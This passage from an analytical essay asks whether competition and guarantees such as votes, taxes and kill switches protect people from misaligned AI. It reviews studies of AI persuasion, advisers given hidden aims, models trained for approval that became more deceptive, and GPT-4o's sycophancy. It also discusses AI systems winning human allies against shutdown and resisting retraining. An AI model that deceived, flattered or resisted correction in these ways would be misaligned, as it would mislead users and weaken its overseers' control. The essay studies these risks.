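The user's goals must lie in or near the convex hull of the systems' goals, which is the set of all weighted averages of those goals. No single system needs goals close to the user's, and nobody has to calculate the weights that match or approximate the user's goals, as long as such weights exist.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by rival drug makers. Each AI prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also prefers its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, and each AI adds 0.3 to the value of its sponsor's:

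| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value to A's AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value to B's AI | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value to C's AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average of the three AIs | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

B's AI and C's AI both prefer the wrong drug. But the average is 0.1 too high for every drug, so adding a constant of −0.1 makes it match the patient's benefit with zero error. Competition then leads the doctor to prescribe drug A. If C's AI persuaded the doctor to prescribe drug C, B's AI would value that outcome at only 0.4, whereas it could get 0.6 by telling the doctor the truth.

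When the match is imperfect, the user can lose up to twice the error, ε. At equilibrium, no company wants to change how its AI answers, though any of them could switch to answering as a perfectly aligned AI would, which would leave the user as well off as with such an AI. The present outcome must therefore score at least as high as the aligned one on each company's goals, and so on any weighted average of them. After adjustment by the constant, the average that matches the user's goals is always within ε of them. Its score can be at most ε too high for the present outcome and at most ε too low for the aligned one, so the user loses at most 2ε. With an error of 0.05, a user who would get 0.90 from a perfectly aligned AI gets at least 0.80.

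This proof requires the user to act the same way whichever company switches. That holds if an aligned AI could tell the user the best action outright, or if the user tests all the systems and then relies only on the best one, as an employer might before signing a contract.

Consulting a variety of systems isn't enough if they don't respond to one another. In another of the paper's examples, a judge consults one AI whose goal is always a conviction and another whose goal is always an acquittal. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each AI ignores the other, the prosecution's AI calls everyone guilty, while the defence's AI calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everybody. But once the prosecution's AI responds to the defence's, it gains by identifying the guilty defendants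 the other called innocent, and in equilibrium the judge is always right.

### How often the condition holds

Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable mixtures of AI goals exist. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, judge 1,000 moral scenarios, and treated its scores as the human's. Then they reworded its instructions in 100 ways and treated each version as a misaligned AI. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single version.

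One model played both the human and all the AIs in that test, so any bias in the model also affected the "human" scores and could not show up as an error. Two other tests used real people's opinions. In one, which compared AI film ratings with the average ratings of real viewers, the best mixture reduced the error by 71 to 75%. A simple average of the AIs did worse than the best single AI, so the improvement depended on how the AIs were weighted. In the other test, mixtures of up to nine language models came closer than any single model to individual Americans' answers to survey questions on subjects such as race and climate.

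The researchers then computed equilibria for small versions of the game with up to six AIs. The user's worst result never fell below the guarantee and usually exceeded it. In most cases, adding a second AI brought a large improvement, which is encouraging for a world with only a few leading companies.

### Biases that do not cancel

The condition fails when every system is biased in the same direction. Suppose exercise would help the doctor's patient more than any drug, with a benefit of 0.65, but all three AIs value it at only 0.35 because no drug maker profits from it. B's AI and C's AI prefer a competitor's drug, which they value at 0.6, to no drug, so none of the three has a reason to mention exercise. The smallest possible error is now 0.2, and the guarantee allows the user to lose up to 0.4.

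Suppose each system's goals are the user's goals plus a shared bias b and a bias of its own. Combining the systems' goals with the right weights may cancel the individual biases, but if the weights add up to 1, b is unchanged. A preference for having people hand more decisions to AI could be such a shared bias. Companies would profit from it, and autonomous systems might have it for their own reasons. The systems could then compete fiercely over which of them should make a decision without any of them advising people to make it themselves.

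Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition might also arise by chance, if every developer aims at the user's goals and misses in a random direction. They derive how many AIs would be enough. With ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world, an error of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives

ln(2 × 10 × 10 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 415

Fewer might do in practice. But the few leading companies train their models in similar ways, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

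The user in this model is also in a stronger position than most people. Only the user acts, so an AI can affect the outcome only by influencing the user's choice. The theorem offers no protection from an AI that can act without people or whose goals no longer depend on what people do. The user also knows each system well enough to allow for its lies. If an AI calls every product excellent, the user learns nothing from the word but isn't fooled by it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user interprets and uses the systems perfectly. They also assume that each company acts alone. Companies that colluded could agree to hide something that one of them would otherwise reveal.

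### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience with much less information. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The audience was 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by an OpenAI model. Each simulated person compared two messages at a time, gave reasons and picked one.

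El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience had preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. The paper's headline figures combine results from different models and training methods, but the table below shows each model's gain beside the change in its own honesty, all for the version with reasons:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
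|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

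These changes sound more dramatic as percentages than they are. Qwen's false posts rose by 189%, but from a very low level, and Llama's became less common. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of personality, misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but on average election disinformation did not.

The audiences were simulated, so the models may have learned to please another language model. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by asking real people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The people chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost the same share as the simulated customers did. Misleading pitches had become only about 0.3 percentage points more common, far too little to explain a six-point lead over an even split. Most of the gain must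 have come from pitches that were more appealing without being false, at least by El and Zou's measure.

This audience couldn't inspect the product or ask questions, and neither seller saw the other's pitch, so nobody could expose a false claim. Exposing false claims is what protects the doctor from the drug makers' systems. The two papers are compatible, since rivalry helps people when rivals can correct one another but may harm them when each rival only tries to make the better impression.

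Companies can also restrict this kind of training. OpenAI blocked an attempt to train one of its models on the election task, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### How real people respond to persuasion

An AI that changes people's minds doesn't necessarily harm them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. An AI can do both in the same conversation.

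Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed nearly 19,000 conversations in which an AI or a human tried to change somebody's mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. On a 100-point scale, AI systems moved opinions on British policy 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence a person and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21 pence.

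Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

People responded to information, which is reassuring, but they could hardly tell whether it was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Each conversation had only one persuader, so nobody else was there to challenge a false claim. The experiment therefore shows that people weighed reasons but were still open to steering.

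Training for persuasion can make this problem worse. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, resembles *Moloch's Bargain* more closely but used real listeners. Models trained to persuade were up to 51% more convincing, according to the London School of Economics' *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. Arguments packed with information were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate.

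*Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of a conversation with an AI weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI remained about as effective when the researchers told participants that it would try to persuade them. It became much less effective only when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned argument. This is good evidence that people respond to reasons and not just to a confident or friendly manner.

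But an AI can also invent its evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. Models allowed to lie could strengthen belief as well as weaken it. People who were argued into a conspiracy theory found the AI more informative than people who were argued out of one, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. Later corrections reversed the effect, however, so a competing adviser could be valuable even after someone has been misled. Instructing the models to provide only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

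### Bad advice that people liked

The clearest case of steering comes from an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, which Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes. They gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Some participants consulted a neutral AI adviser, while others consulted one secretly instructed to promote a worse option.

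The secret instructions increased the preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Yet 87% of participants in the financial scenarios called the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, and 79% did when the researchers also gave it established influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

The honest adviser won more approval, but not by much. A company that steered its users this way would lose about 11 points of approval, or 19 with the added tactics, and a sponsor might pay it far more than the lost approval was worth. Companies that competed only for good ratings would have some reason to be honest, but no one could tell from ratings alone which of them had a hidden aim.

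### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In all these experiments, researchers had people discuss a particular subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point. Others used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

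Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Being able to choose what they talked about seems to have protected people better than being able to judge arguments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a broader version of this point. Political campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to highly persuasive AI, but Tadepalli finds no evidence that it is this persuasive outside studies.

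The protection is weaker for subjects that people bring up themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot what to buy, or which AI company to trust, has started the conversation that the company would want. A one-point shift could also decide a very close contest if a widely used system pushed everyone in the same direction. And a biased system could target undecided people, whereas the chatbot in this experiment argued against views that people already held.

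Even strong effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained after one month. A company that wants lasting loyalty would therefore have to keep persuading people, but a temporary effect could be enough for a contender that needs their support on a single day.

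People can also learn to resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief instruction about AI gave people some protection. The results on conspiracy theories suggest that announcing an intention to persuade may not be enough to help people resist.

### Voting for the best chatbot

Chatbot Arena is a website where companies compete directly for human votes. Anyone can submit a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking that the press and the industry follow closely. Since voters don't know which company's model wrote which answer, they can't favor a well-known company.

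Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete there. They found that the site let some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

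Luck alone can make it worthwhile to enter a model more than once. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 under one and 1,069 under the other. Four other models ranked between the two copies. On the site's scale, a 17-point gap implies that the higher-rated model should win about 52% of contests between them, but because the copies were identical, the true figure was 50%. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

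Companies can also train their models to rank well on the site. They collect visitors' questions through the models they place there, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of the site's data in a model's training from nothing to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the site's ranking rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

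Voters may still have picked the better answer almost every time, while companies gained an advantage by choosing which results to publish. This selective publication misled people who relied on the ranking to choose a model. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Those rules would make the ranking less misleading without requiring voters to do anything more.

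Better rules would not change what voters can judge. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that rankings based on votes measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions, which may reveal little about its performance on long and important tasks. Somebody who reads two medical answers for a minute can tell which is clearer, but perhaps not which is safer. When people vote on things they can check, such as whether a joke is funny, these rankings may serve them very well.

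### GPT-4o's flattery and its defenders

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The following week, it admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Human approval had helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and concluded that this had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. The small number of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release.

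Users rated each answer quickly, and compliments are pleasant to receive, so their ratings steered the model towards flattery. The flattery became obvious when people compared many answers and shared the worst examples online, and within days public complaints got OpenAI to reverse the change. Users were won over individually but could choose well together because the fault was easy to see and OpenAI still controlled the model. A subtler bias, like the one in Sabour and colleagues' advisers, might not have produced any complaints.

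GPT-4o remained popular. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some users preferred it for creative writing, while others missed its warmth or thought of it as a friend. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Its defenders campaigned again, but the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

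The users had much more leverage the first time. In August, OpenAI risked angering many customers just as it launched its most important product. By February most of them had moved on, and those who remained were too few to change the decision, however strongly they felt.

It is harder to tell whether the campaigners who wanted to keep GPT-4o were choosing well. By 2026 the model's tendency to flatter was public knowledge, and several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with it had contributed to suicides. The campaigners were not necessarily deceived, and many may have known better than OpenAI what was useful to them. But training on human approval had also shaped the warmth they wanted to keep, so their attachment is weak evidence that the model was good for them.

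GPT-4o's training made it pleasant to talk to, and thousands of people later opposed its retirement. It didn't need a plan to win their support. A misaligned system could gain human allies in the same way, and they might defend it against people trying to switch it off.

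## Whether leverage held now can be turned into lasting guarantees

Suppose people judge two rival AI systems correctly and back the one that makes a fair offer, which is a fifth of everything it produces each year in return for their help. While the contest lasts, the system has to keep paying because it could lose if it misses a payment. Once it has won, it can stop paying and keep that fifth without consequence. People who foresee this should value the offer at little more than the payments they expect before the contest ends. Temporary members of the Security Council had the same problem, and the extra aid they received stopped soon after their terms ended.

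Kingmakers therefore need a credible commitment that outlasts their usefulness. The best-studied example is the right to vote.

### Why the rich let the poor vote

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the wealthy minorities who ran most Western governments gave the vote to poorer men, even though those men were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did this to make a promise believable.

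Their model can be illustrated with a country of 90 poor people, who earn 10 a year each, and 10 rich people, who earn 210 each. The rich govern. They could tax all incomes at up to 30%, because at a higher rate people would switch to work that the government cannot tax. If they taxed at 30% and shared out the proceeds equally, each poor person would have 16 and each rich person 156.

In the model, the poor can revolt, and a revolution always succeeds. It takes everything from the rich but also destroys some of the country's wealth. A revolution during a crisis, such as a slump or a lost war, would leave each poor person with 14 a year from then on. A revolution in an ordinary year would leave them with nothing, so the rich have no reason to pay them then.

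When a crisis comes, the rich could offer the full 16. The poor would accept if they expected to get it every year, but the rich will stop paying once the danger has passed. Let q be the chance that any given year brings a crisis, and δ the value today of a unit of next year's income. An offer that the rich honour only in crisis years is worth as much to a poor person as a steady income of

10 + 6 × (1 − δ × (1 − q))

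If δ is 0.9 and a crisis occurs one year in ten, this comes to 11.1, so the poor would do better to revolt and get 14. The rich extend the vote to prevent that. The poor are then the majority of voters and can set the tax at 30% themselves, in ordinary years as well as in crises. This prevents a revolt, which the promise could not do, because the rich no longer decide next year's tax.

If a crisis comes in eight years out of ten, the same offer is worth 14.9, and the rich can keep the peace and stay in power by paying whenever they have to. A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party and built a welfare state in the 1880s without giving parliament control of the government. They later corrected the formal proposition behind this result, and *Democratization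 as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction, so the reasoning is more reliable than the exact dividing line.

People bargaining with AI systems could be worse off than the poor in this model, who regain their leverage in the next crisis. If people never regained theirs, q would be zero and the offer would be worth only 10.6.

Binding promises might not help people gain power either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) analyses a simpler model in which the two groups can make binding agreements, and finds that the rich then never extend the vote. In the example above, a binding promise of 15 a year would have prevented the revolution and cost each rich person 45 a year instead of 54. An AI system that could bind itself might likewise offer people a secure income and keep every decision for itself.

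### How well the history fits

The timing of several reforms supports the model. Britain's 1867 Reform Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, followed a slump and riots in Hyde Park. Swedish conservatives accepted democracy in 1918, after revolution in Russia and amid mass protests at home. Redistribution followed in Britain, where taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, though the First World War must explain part of that increase. The share of ten-year-olds in school also rose, from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

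Acemoglu and Robinson also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the first Reform Act in 1832, who said his principle was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2017) argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change such as universal suffrage, not an uprising. On either reading, Grey made a limited concession to avoid a larger loss.

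An early version of Grey's bill survived a vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared members' votes with events in the areas they represented. Petitions and peaceful agitation had the most influence, violent unrest in towns had some, and rural riots had none. Their earlier study had linked the rural riots to reformers' victories in that year's election, but Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalysed that study and found that the evidence doesn't support the link.

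Evidence from other countries is mixed as well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a study of about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, more than half of which involved the kind of conflict over resources that the model describes. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) concluded that most transitions since 1800 were messier than theories of deliberate choice suggest. By Treisman's count, rulers chose democracy deliberately in only about a third of cases and blundered into it in the rest. The Academy objects that this count defines mistakes very broadly.

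A ruling group might also share the vote without being threatened. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that a wider vote can stop politicians from buying support. Suppose 100 people have $1 each, and only 50 of them can vote. One party promises to spend all $100 on sewers worth $3 to each person. Its rival promises $3.03 each to 33 voters and nothing to anyone else. The rival wins, nobody builds the sewers, and the other 17 voters lose their dollar. If all 100 people can vote, the rival needs 51 votes and can offer less than $2 for each, so the party promising sewers wins. The 17 voters therefore have good reason to want a wider vote, and the other 33 lose only three cents each.

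British cities badly needed sewers. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years, and epidemics spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, with much of it going to public health, while poor relief fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to under 1% for most of the century. These figures fit poorly with a theory that extending the vote mainly led to redistribution. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may also have mattered, and present their account as complementary to that explanation.

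If they are right, people with no leverage could still gain a lasting say, as long as those in power would benefit from it. The British rich benefited from sharing power because cholera could kill them too. Today's company owners and politicians still share many needs with the public, but autonomous AI systems would not be vulnerable to human diseases. They might want more decision-makers involved so that they could restrain one another, but they could add other AI systems instead of people.

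The 1832 Act also shows how a ruling group can divide its opponents. Fielding's *The 'Great' Reform Act of 1832* argues that the Act's purpose was to give middle-class men the vote so that working-class men need not have it. A radical newspaper of 1831, which Osborne reprints, compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. Worn out by their demands, he pays the five strongest in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. An AI system could make a similar offer to the people who run power stations and chip factories. To avoid being divided this way, everyone else would need to reach an agreement with those workers before the offers arrived.

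### Whether votes would still bind

Governments can take the vote away from the poor after granting it, though Acemoglu and Robinson's model rules this out. France introduced universal male suffrage after its 1848 revolution and took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that reversal becomes harder once political parties have formed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that trade unions also defend democracy and that the public gains more control over the army. It also notes that all 27 countries that one dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020, but this comparison leaves out what happened in between, including the Nazi dictatorship in Germany.

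How secure the vote is depends on how much it would cost to take away. In the earlier example, democracy costs each rich person 54 a year. If they value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the total over time is 540. A coup that cost each of them 1,000 in bribes, lost trade and personal danger would therefore leave them worse off, but they would gain from it if drones and AI police reduced that cost to 300.

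Voters could make a coup less attractive by taxing less. At a rate of 15%, democracy would cost each rich person only 270 in total, so a coup costing 300 would no longer be worth it. But voters cannot easily promise to keep the rate low. Acemoglu and Robinson later used this problem to explain why some countries have swung back and forth between democracy and dictatorship.

People can also keep the legal right to vote after it has lost its effect. After the American Civil War, former slaves in the South gained the vote, but planters kept their cheap labour by restricting workers' movement and using intimidation and violence. Southern states later took the vote from most Black citizens. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all human voters could end up in a similar position once AI systems did the work of police and soldiers. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment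 of AI* warns that outsiders may not notice this in advance, because much government use of AI is secret and contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data about that use.

### Chips in exchange for access

Some countries already have leverage that may not last. A 2026 Forethought analysis examines "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which have no company likely to build superintelligence first. Forethought expects American companies to do so, after which the United States could dominate the world economy. Until then, the United States needs its allies' chips, chip-making equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. This makes the middle powers kingmakers between two stronger states, and their strongest threat is to supply China instead.

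Forethought wants other countries to demand, in return for their support, access to the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. This might be enough to keep them prosperous. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain from AI will go to the owners of the factories and expertise used alongside it, most of which are outside the United States.

The United States might cut its allies off once it had superintelligence and no longer needed their chips. Forethought therefore suggests giving the allies "kill switches", an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project, so that they could destroy American data centres if they lost access. If breaking the agreement would gain the United States 100, and the allies could destroy data centres worth 150, it should keep its word as long as it thinks they are more than two-thirds likely to do so.

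An ally that did so would risk retaliation from a much stronger country, so the United States might doubt that any ally would do it. The United States could also build new data centres beyond the switches' reach. Once the switches put less than 100 at risk, they would not protect the agreement even if they were certain to be used. Forethought thinks governments will seriously consider such switches only after the world understands how powerful AI is becoming. By then the United States may be close to managing without its allies, which would leave little time to negotiate.

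People facing autonomous AI systems already have such a switch because they control the electricity, so they would only have to keep it.

### Ownership, taxes and legal limits

Other proposals would give people property, income or legal protection that might outlast their usefulness. They differ in who could cancel them and at what cost:

| Guarantee | Who could revoke it | What revoking it would cost them | When people need to secure it |
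|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies | The company's home government, or insiders who issue themselves new shares | The trust of other investors, which matters while companies need outside money | While people have wages to invest or votes to claim a share |
| Computing power on home soil | A foreign army, or suppliers who stop sending chips | A war, or lost sales | While suppliers need the buyers, and again whenever the chips wear out |
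| A tax on AI use | Any later legislature | Revenue, and the support of people who receive the money | While lawmakers need voters more than AI companies |
| Limits on AI ownership or voting | A legislature or a constitutional majority | Little, if the owners of AI want the change | Before AI systems have property or votes to defend |
| Kill switches on data centres | The host country, by disabling them or building elsewhere | The data centres, if the other side notices and dares to act | While the host still needs the other side's chips |
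| AI systems that refuse to violate people's rights | Whoever can retrain or replace them | The systems' services, and perhaps their resistance | Before armies and police depend on AI |

People can keep property after they lose the leverage that won it for them. After the communists' success in China alarmed their governments, South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949 and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson present these reforms as responses to the threat of revolution. In the longer version of their model, one large transfer can be enough if it allows poor people to start building wealth. But the Korean and Taiwanese farmers worked their land, and a government that took it back would have needed other people to grow the food. It would be easier to do without people who only held shares in an AI company.

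The legal form of ownership matters too. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend paid to each resident. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. A constitution could protect both the capital and the payments of a public fund that owned AI shares, but only while officials obeyed it.

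Shares in a foreign company are harder to protect. Forethought suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies when the companies sell shares to the public, in return for guaranteed access. A country that bought 10% of a company would own only 5% if the company doubled the number of shares and gave the new ones to insiders, and it would have to sue in the courts of the company's home country. One of Forethought's readers noted that Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are still British companies, which Britain could take over as a last resort. But most of the chips they rely on might be abroad.

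Irwin and colleagues would tax sales of tokens, the pieces of text by which companies measure and bill the use of their models. The tax would go to the government of the country where the customer is, wherever the data centre stands, so countries without AI companies of their own could collect it. Because companies might under-report their tokens, cloud providers would check the counts. Where they could not, the government would charge an average rate for that type of model. Irwin and colleagues do not yet have a complete solution for companies that run free models on their own machines.

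Foreign governments could retaliate against the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and Irwin and colleagues recommend that countries act together. The tax would also exempt sales between businesses, so it would cover a shrinking share of the economy if AI-run companies traded increasingly with each other.

Their advice on timing is inconsistent. They want governments to pass the tax early, but suggest that it could begin only when AI brings transformative growth, to avoid discouraging innovation. AI companies may be at their most powerful by then. A law passed now could set a rate that rose automatically with AI's share of the economy, but companies would still have years to lobby for its repeal. Acemoglu and Robinson observe that social security is harder to cut than most other redistribution, so the tax might last longer if it funded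 a regular income for many voters.

Laws could also stop AI systems from owning property or voting. The strongest legal limits cannot be removed without the consent of the people they protect. Under the American constitution, for example, no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate unless it agrees. A similar clause could prevent AI systems from being given the right to vote unless a majority of human voters approved.

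Such a limit is much easier to pass before AI systems have votes. The parties and organisations that make democracy hard to reverse would form around AI voters too, and by then those voters might be the majority. A ban on AI property would be harder to enforce, because a person could own a company on paper and let an AI make all its decisions. The ban would also remove the stake in peaceful trade that Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have.

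### AI systems that refuse orders

If AI systems take over the work of soldiers, police and officials, any guarantee will depend on those systems' willingness to uphold it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in their model specifications and government contracts. Tom Davidson, who had argued that one AI informer could expose the rest, said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that people should hand control to AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, rather than to systems that obey a chief executive or a president.

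Forethought's plan for the middle powers ends with a proposal that American superintelligence would refuse to help the United States conquer or coerce other countries. The United States could still become far richer than its allies and defend itself, so it would give up little that it wants, and the allies would have less reason to threaten its data centres. The allies' citizens could be rich and free even if their countries mattered much less.

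To be certain of this, the allies would need to know that the United States could not attack them however hard it tried. It could try to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or bomb the data centres. An AI that could defeat all those attempts would hold military and political power permanently, which Forethought admits might seem insane to Americans. Besides checking how the AI was trained, the allies would have to judge who would win a civil war between it and the people trying to remove it.

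A strong objection to any complete guarantee is that an AI nobody could correct would keep its promises, but its faults would also be permanent. If its training had gone slightly wrong, or if people wanted something different fifty years later, no election could change it. To protect themselves from one another, people would also have given up their ability to switch AI off, which is a large part of their present leverage.

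A partial guarantee would be less dangerous. Suppose changing the AI's rules required four of five governments to agree. No single president could turn the AI against the public, but four governments could still repair a fault. They could also agree to turn the AI against the fifth, so countries would care a great deal about who held the other votes.

Forethought thinks the realistic path is to give such systems more control gradually. This would let people test the systems on smaller matters first. But there might be no clear moment when people lost the power to take control back, so they could give it up permanently without deciding to. Forethought also advises the middle powers to start pressing now, while they have more leverage, to see the rules that govern AI in the American government and for military AI that obeys international law.

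This assumes that developers can still choose how the AI behaves. An autonomous system with its own goals would have to accept such a restraint voluntarily, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people could not tell whether it had. In that case, people would have to build in the restraint while companies can still retrain their systems, before any contest between autonomous systems begins.
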